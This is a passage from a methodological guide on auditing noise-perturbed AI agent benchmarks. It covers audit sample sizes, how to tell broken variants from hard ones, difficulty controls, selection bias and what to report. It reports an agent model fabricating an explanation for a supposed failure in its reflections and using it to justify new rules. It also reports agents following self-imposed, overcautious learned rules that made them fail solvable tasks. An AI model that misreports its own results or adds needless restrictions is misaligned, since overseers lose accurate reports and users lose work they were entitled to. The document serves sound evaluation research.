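A clean sample of 30 is therefore weak evidence against a small drop. If 5% of a batch is invalid, a sample of 30 will contain no invalid variants about 21% of the time. Most of RSE-Bench's benchmarks have only 160 tasks, so checking 30 covers a good part of the set and slightly lowers the upper limit on invalid variants, to 13, or about 8%.

Combining the six benchmarks gives 180 variants for each noise type. If none had failed, the average invalid share would be at most about 1.7%, although a single benchmark could still have up to about 9.5%. At the 1.7% limit, impossible variants could account for nearly half of the 3.6% loss from instruction noise in the final test and about a quarter of the 6.3% loss from evidence noise. So even a perfect audit result would leave the smaller effect open to doubt. For evidence noise, each of the 180 draws is a group, so a builder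 shouldn't count several questions about one page as separate evidence.

These limits also assume that reviewers catch every invalid variant. If they catch only 70% and find none in a sample of 30, the upper limit on the share of invalid variants is 13.6% instead of 9.5%.

RealGUINoise shows how much sample size can matter. If the solvers in its pilot completed 18 noisy tasks, up to 15% of the variants could still be impossible, enough to explain OpenManus's whole loss of 13.8%. If they completed 36, at most 8% could be impossible, too few to explain any agent's whole loss. Either way, impossible variants can't explain AppAgent's much larger loss unless they are concentrated among the mobile tasks.

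Some test sets are small enough to check in full. With two readers, checking all 472 of REFLECT's pairs takes 944 readings, fewer than the 1,080 or more that RSE-Bench needs for a sample of 360 variants with three readers each. Checking every variant of RSE-Bench's two noise types, which have 930 each, would take about 5,600 readings. A builder with limited time could check a small sample of the training variants and every variant in the final test, since the reported drop comes from the final test.

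### When a sampled variant fails

RSE-Bench removes any sampled variant that fails the audit. This improves the set very little, because most of the invalid variants are outside the sample. If 16 of 160 variants are invalid and a random sample of 30 contains three of them, removing those three lowers the invalid share only from 10% to about 8% (13 of 157).

The three failures are more useful as an estimate of how many variants are invalid overall. Three out of 30 is 10%, with a 95% interval from about 2% to 27%. The builder should publish the rate found before any removals, so that readers can correct the measured drop for it. If the builder removes the failures and then reports that all the audited variants are valid, readers will assume that the unaudited ones are too.

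SameFact reports that 15 of the 120 pairs in its audit failed, which suggests that between about 8% and 20% of all 300 pairs would fail the same check. The main results include all 300. Chen and colleagues call the 87.5% pass rate conservative because they counted a pair as failed if even one annotator objected, and nobody settled the disagreements.

The faulty pairs probably don't overturn the main finding. For Qwen3.8-27B, changing the safety fact altered judgments by 73.2 points and choices of action by 42.0 points. Both numbers come from the same pairs, so faulty pairs that had no effect on the model would lower both by the same proportion and couldn't create a gap that large.

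A perturbation test has no such protection, because the clean tasks are sound and the new faults are only in the variants. After a failure, the builder should find its cause and check every variant that the same prompt or rule produced. For example, if a model added a second March lamp order to one variant, a program can search the others for added orders that match the request. The builder should repair or regenerate the affected variants and draw a new random sample, because the old one can't show whether the repair worked. If the new sample also contains failures, the builder should review the whole batch by hand or leave that perturbation type out of the test.

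## Telling a harder variant from a broken one after the run

An audit of 30 variants can easily miss a few invalid ones, so some will reach the agents. The tester has another chance to find them in the results, because agents often fail in a different pattern on a broken variant than on a hard one. The patterns overlap, so the tester can use them to choose which variants to inspect, but they aren't enough to justify deleting one.

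### Signs in the results

| Sign | If the variant is broken | If it is only hard | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every agent fails, though most solve the clean task | It has no solution, or the grader expects the wrong result | No tested agent is good enough yet | Look for a witness |
| Strong agents lose more points than weak ones | Impossible variants cost strong agents more successes | The change costs every agent the same share of its successes | See whether the strong agents fail the same variants |
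| Runs end at the step limit | The shortest recovery doesn't fit the budget | The agent wastes steps | Count the steps in the shortest recovery, then rerun with a larger budget |
| Agents report a contradiction | Two facts really do conflict | The agent misread one of them | Look up both facts |
| The final state looks right, but the grader fails it | The expected state is out of date | The right result is in the wrong place | Compare the final state with the invariants by hand |

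When every agent fails a variant, the result is less likely to be chance if many of them solved the clean task. If eight agents solve a clean refund task and all eight fail its variant, the tester should inspect that variant first. If only one of the eight solved the clean task, that agent's failure on the variant could easily be chance.

One agent's success can also show that a variant is solvable when other agents fail it. In *When Non-Adversarial Noise Hurts Learning*, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash solved all 80 of RSE-Bench's household tasks with evidence noise in each of three runs, so all 80 variants are solvable if the simulator's verdicts are right. In that case, impossible variants can't explain why GPT-5.2, using the same learning method, fell from 97.1% on the clean tasks to 88.3% on these variants.

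The second sign is weak by itself. A fair perturbation that makes every agent fail a tenth of the tasks it could do lowers each agent's score exactly as much as making 10% of the variants impossible. The overlap between failures is more informative. If three strong agents each fail 20% of 110 variants for unrelated reasons, all three will fail the same variant only about once. If all three fail the same ten variants, the tester should inspect those ten, although agents also tend to fail the same hard variants.

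An agent may reach the step limit even when the task can be solved within it. One RSE-Bench agent finished a clean spreadsheet task in 13 steps. When a few irrelevant sentences were added to the request, it used all 40 steps and never submitted an answer. Its learned rules told it to list every worksheet and check the workbook's structure before writing anything, and the added text gave it more to check. The same model without learned rules solved the noisy version within the same limit.

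Chen and colleagues report the average number of actions before an agent succeeds, fails or times out. This average can hide a few runs that used the whole budget, so testers should also report how many runs hit the limit, separately for clean tasks and variants. In one RSE-Bench test, an agent that had learned its rules under noise exhausted its budget on 9 of 50 noisy tasks and, with the same rules, on 6 of 50 clean ones, so the noise in the final test wasn't the main cause.

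An agent's complaint about a contradiction is useful because the tester can check it. If an agent says that two March orders contain a lamp, one database query will show whether they do. The absence of a complaint is poor evidence that a variant is sound, since the agent in Xu and colleagues' audit rarely remarked on anything unusual.

Testers should rely on complaints the agent makes during the run rather than ask it afterwards why it failed. RSE-Bench's binding noise sometimes gives the learning component the wrong verdict. In 16 cases, it paired a successful run with another run's failing score, and the model's reflections consistently described the success as a failure. In one of these cases, the model invented a cause for the supposed failure and used it to justify two new rules.

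A run can deserve a fail even when its final state looks right. In another RSE-Bench spreadsheet, the agent calculated the correct value but left it in a spare column, because it was following a rule, learned under noise, not to modify unnamed parts of a workbook. The grader compares specified cells, so the fail was correct. It would have been wrong if the agent had filled the correct cell but the expected workbook still contained the value from before the perturbation.

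### Three noise types with total losses

In RealGUINoise, the benchmark of noisy websites and phone apps, Wu and colleagues found relative losses of up to 100% for individual noise types. Three of the worst were an incoming call that covers the phone's screen, a heads-up notification (a banner that appears over the app in use), and a web page embedded as a window inside another. They don't give the number of tasks for each type, but it can be estimated from their other figures.

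The 35 phone tasks come from five apps, seven from each, and there are seven types of phone noise, so each type probably covers five tasks, one per app. Only two agents attempted the phone tasks. Each solved 14 of the 35 clean tasks, so five tasks would give about four clean successes between the two agents.

The losses under visual noise set a firmer limit. On the four visual types, one agent lost 12.5% of its successes and the other lost 62.5%, which is consistent with eight clean successes per agent. That leaves six clean successes per agent, or 12 in all, for the call, the notification and a keyboard disturbance.

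Across all types, phone noise removed 16 of the 28 clean successes. If every type removed successes at that rate, a type with four clean successes would lose all of them about 11% of the time, and at least two of the seven types would lose all of theirs about one time in six. Two types losing every success on the phone could therefore be partly bad luck.

Chance is a much less likely explanation for the embedded page. The 172 web tasks include four or five per noise type, and up to five agents attempted them. Some agents probably skipped tasks, because WebVoyager's clean score of 31.3% isn't possible on 172 pass-or-fail tasks (53 successes give 30.8% and 54 give 31.4%). Self-Operating Computer, the strongest agent, solved 71.4% of noisy tasks overall. If it attempted five tasks with an embedded page and they were no harder than its other noisy tasks, it would have only about a 0.2% chance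 of failing all five. Visual noise, the category that includes embedded pages, also caused the smallest average loss, 16.0%.

| Noise type | Agents | Tasks (estimated) | Check that would settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incoming call | 2 | 5 | A script declines the call, then repeats the steps of a successful clean run |
| Heads-up notification | 2 | 5 | A person watches the recordings and grades the final screens, then a script attempts any task still unsolved |
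| Embedded page | Up to 5 | 4 or 5 | A person attempts every task from screenshots, within ten steps |

For the call variant, the script should send its taps through the same interface the agents use. If it finishes within the ten-step limit, the variant is solvable. The tester should also read the call screen, because the paper's example displays "Emergency" and "Answer this call!" An agent that answers isn't clearly wrong, so these variants may have changed what a sensible agent should do.

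The recordings are the first thing to check for the notification. Wu and colleagues measure how far a noisy run departs from the clean one by dividing the number of added, missing and changed steps by the clean run's length. For Mobile-Agent-E, this was 1.69 under visual noise, where it kept about seven of its eight successes. It was only 0.34 under the call and the notification, even though the agent apparently solved none of those tasks.

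The agent may have followed its usual route until something blocked the last steps, or the grader may have failed a correct result. The agent may also have failed most of these tasks in the clean version and repeated the same failing steps in the perturbed one.

The grader, GPT-5.5, is told which noise type was used, so the second grading should hide that label. Wu and colleagues keep the full recordings, which allows regrading without rerunning the agents.

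People should try the tasks on the embedded page. An agent that reads a page's code might overlook the contents of an embedded window, but Self-Operating Computer works from screenshots alone and should see what a person sees. If people complete all the tasks, the variants are solvable and the agents are probably responsible for the drop in performance. If people fail too, someone should find out what stopped them before calling the variants broken.

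Wu and colleagues' pilot study doesn't answer the question, because its sample probably didn't include all 42 noise types. According to an appendix, annotators were instructed to report any task that the noise itself blocked, so that the team could revise or exclude it. The claim that annotators completed every task may therefore describe only the sample left after these changes. The three types together probably cover only about 15 variants, few enough to check all of them.

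### Controls for difficulty

An edit can lower success just by making the task longer. To measure this effect, the tester adds irrelevant text of the same length to the same clean tasks. In the refund task, if the edit is "My sister might want the lamp after all", the irrelevant text could be "My sister moved to a new flat yesterday", which also has eight words. Suppose the agent solves 80% of clean tasks, 77% with the sentence about the flat, and 55% with the sentence about the lamp. The extra length then accounts for 3 points of the 25-point drop, and the meaning of the lamp sentence accounts for the other 22.

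This control shows reviewers where to look, because if each sentence had lowered the score by 25 points, the ambiguity could not have been the main cause. It doesn't show whether those 22 points are fair, since the sentence may distract a careless agent or leave a careful one unsure what the customer wants.

RSE-Bench has some of the material for such a comparison. Its instruction noise includes text from outside the task's subject, true but irrelevant details about the task's own files, and pointers to a different concern in those files. The main results combine these three types, so readers can't separate the effect of extra words from the effect of words that sound relevant. A tester comparing the types would also have to match their lengths.

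When runs end at the step limit, the tester can rerun both the clean tasks and the variants with a larger step budget. Wu and colleagues describe an agent that had to find a white dress in an online shop. It clicked a deceptive banner, landed on a page with a notice that it had been hijacked, and searched the page's source code for the dress. It then returned to the search box and submitted the right query, but ran out of its ten steps. With a few more, it might well have finished.

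A success with 20 steps shows that the task can be solved, but not that ten steps are enough. The tester still has to count the steps in the shortest recovery. If closing the banner's page and searching again takes six steps, the ten-step variant was fair and the agent wasted steps. If it takes 12, the ten-step variant was impossible. If the agent still fails with 20 steps, the rerun doesn't show whether the variant was harder or broken.

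The most useful control, where the design allows it, is to run the same agent without the component under test. RSE-Bench tests skills, its term for the lessons that agents save from earlier tasks, so it also ran the model with no skills.

| Agent on the spreadsheet tasks | Clean | Instruction noise | Evidence noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without learned skills | 79.6% | 83.8% | 82.5% |
| With skills learned on clean tasks | 90.0% | 77.5% | 78.8% |

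Under instruction noise, the skilled agent lost 12.5 points, while the agent without skills gained 4. If broken variants had caused the skilled agent's loss, the agent without skills should have lost about 11 points. Hints may have raised its score, though, so results for individual tasks are better evidence. In a separate test of 50 tasks with evidence noise, the skilled agent solved 14 tasks in their clean form and 9 in their noisy form, losing six and gaining one. The agent without skills solved the noisy form of all six lost tasks, so each was solvable within the same budget.

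In one spreadsheet task, the skilled agent took 21 steps on the clean version but stopped after 13 on the noisy one because it relied on an assumption that the added material had made false. The task was still solvable, and the noise revealed a weakness in the learned skills.

Chen and colleagues keep an agent's stored skills fixed and change only how it chooses the next action. If the agent solves a variant only after this change, the variant was solvable. For both controls, a failure is weak evidence that the variant is broken, because the task may just be too hard for that model.

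### Two selection errors

Checking only the failures for broken variants removes false failures but leaves false successes in place, as in the CIFAR-10 audit by Bartoldson and colleagues.

RealGUINoise's grader could produce false successes because it is instructed to pass any run in which the agent performed the correct action at some point, even if the agent later became confused. An agent that selects the right dress and then replaces it with another could pass. People who review only failed runs would miss such cases.

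Keeping only the variants that some model has solved discards valid variants that are too hard for the available models. It does guarantee that every remaining variant is solvable, if the grader is right.

Suppose a test has 110 variants, of which 10 are invalid and 100 are valid. No model solves the invalid variants or 20 of the valid ones. The tested agent solves 60 of the remaining 80. It also solves 80% of the unperturbed base tasks behind each of these three groups.

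| Variants counted | Number | Solved | Success rate | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All variants | 110 | 60 | 54.5% | 25.5 points |
| Only those that some model solved | 80 | 60 | 75% | 5 points |
| All valid variants | 100 | 60 | 60% | 20 points |

The drop is about 5 points too large without a filter and 15 points too small with it. The filter increases the error here because it removes two valid variants for every invalid one.

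Filtering can also hide progress. Suppose a new agent solves the same 60 variants as the older agent, plus ten of the 20 that no earlier model solved. Its true drop is 10 points, half the older agent's. On the filtered set both agents score 75%, because the filter removed the ten variants that only the new agent solved.

Checking only the failures would give the right answer in this example, because all ten invalid variants are among them. Now suppose six of the agent's 60 successes came from variants whose new wording revealed the order number. The agent then solved only 54 of 94 valid variants, or 57.4%. The true drop is 22.6 points, but a tester who checked only the failures would still report 20.

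The tester should have reviewers check the failures and a random sample of the successes without seeing the scores. If no model solves a variant, a person or a script should try it. If either succeeds, the variant stays unless a reviewer finds another fault. If nobody can solve it or explain what is wrong with it, the tester should label it doubtful and report results with and without it.

RSE-Bench also finds cases worth studying by selecting tasks that the model solves both without skills and with skills learned on clean data, but fails with skills learned under noise. This picks out eight spreadsheet tasks for instruction noise and 11 for evidence noise, and excludes tasks that are simply hard. It is a good way to find examples, but a tester shouldn't calculate a performance drop from them, because the filter keeps only tasks that the model fails with skills learned under noise.

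### What to report

Suppose a tester publishes only that the shop agent scored 80% on clean tasks and 64% on variants, a drop of 16 points. The variants come from three kinds of change, each applied to the same 100 tasks. In the third, each tool call fails 30% of the time, the agent gets three attempts per call, and every task needs eight calls. A fuller report would look like this.

| | Reworded request | Added order | Random tool errors |
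|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates generated | 128 | 160 | 100 |
| Rejected by a program | 5 (changed a name or amount) | 20 (altered an existing order) | 0 |
| Rejected by reviewers | 23 (item unclear) | 40 (second order fits the request) | 0 |
| Variants kept | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Invalid in a random audit of 60 | 0 (up to 4.9%) | 3 (1% to 14%) | 0 (up to 4.9%) |
| Known ceiling | 100% | 100% | 80% |
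| Clean success | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Success on variants | 74% | 58% | 60% |
| Measured drop | 6 points | 22 points | 20 points |
| Doubtful variants | 2 | 12 | 0 |
| Drop without doubtful variants | 4.1 points | 13.6 points | 20 points |

Reviewers and programs rejected 60 of 160 added orders, so adding an order often breaks the task, and some bad variants probably passed the checks. Other builders can use the reasons for rejection to decide which rules to add.

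A variant is doubtful if it failed the audit or if no agent, script or person has solved it. The shop agent failed all 14 doubtful variants. It had solved the clean tasks for both doubtful rewordings and for ten of the 12 doubtful orders. The last row leaves out the doubtful variants and their clean tasks.

For the added orders, the drop is between 13.6 and 22 points, depending on how many of the 12 doubtful variants are valid. If 5% of the 100 variants are invalid, as in the audited sample, the correction formula gives a drop of about 19 points. In that case, most of the doubtful variants are probably valid but hard, and deleting all 12 would understate the drop.

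A perfect agent could finish only 80% of the runs with tool errors, so the agent's 60% success rate corresponds to 75% of the runs that could be finished. The agent therefore accounts for only about 5 points of the drop, although the raw scores make the tool errors look almost as harmful as the added orders. With this correction and the estimate of 19 points for the added orders, the average drop across the three changes is about 10 points instead of 16.

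Rewording lowered the agent's measured score by 6 points. If 4.9% of the variants are impossible, which the audit can't rule out, the true drop is about 2 points. Differences that small can come from chance. In one RSE-Bench condition with 80 tasks, scores had a standard deviation of 3.15 points across three repetitions. The tester would need more tasks or repeated runs before claiming that rewording hurts this agent.
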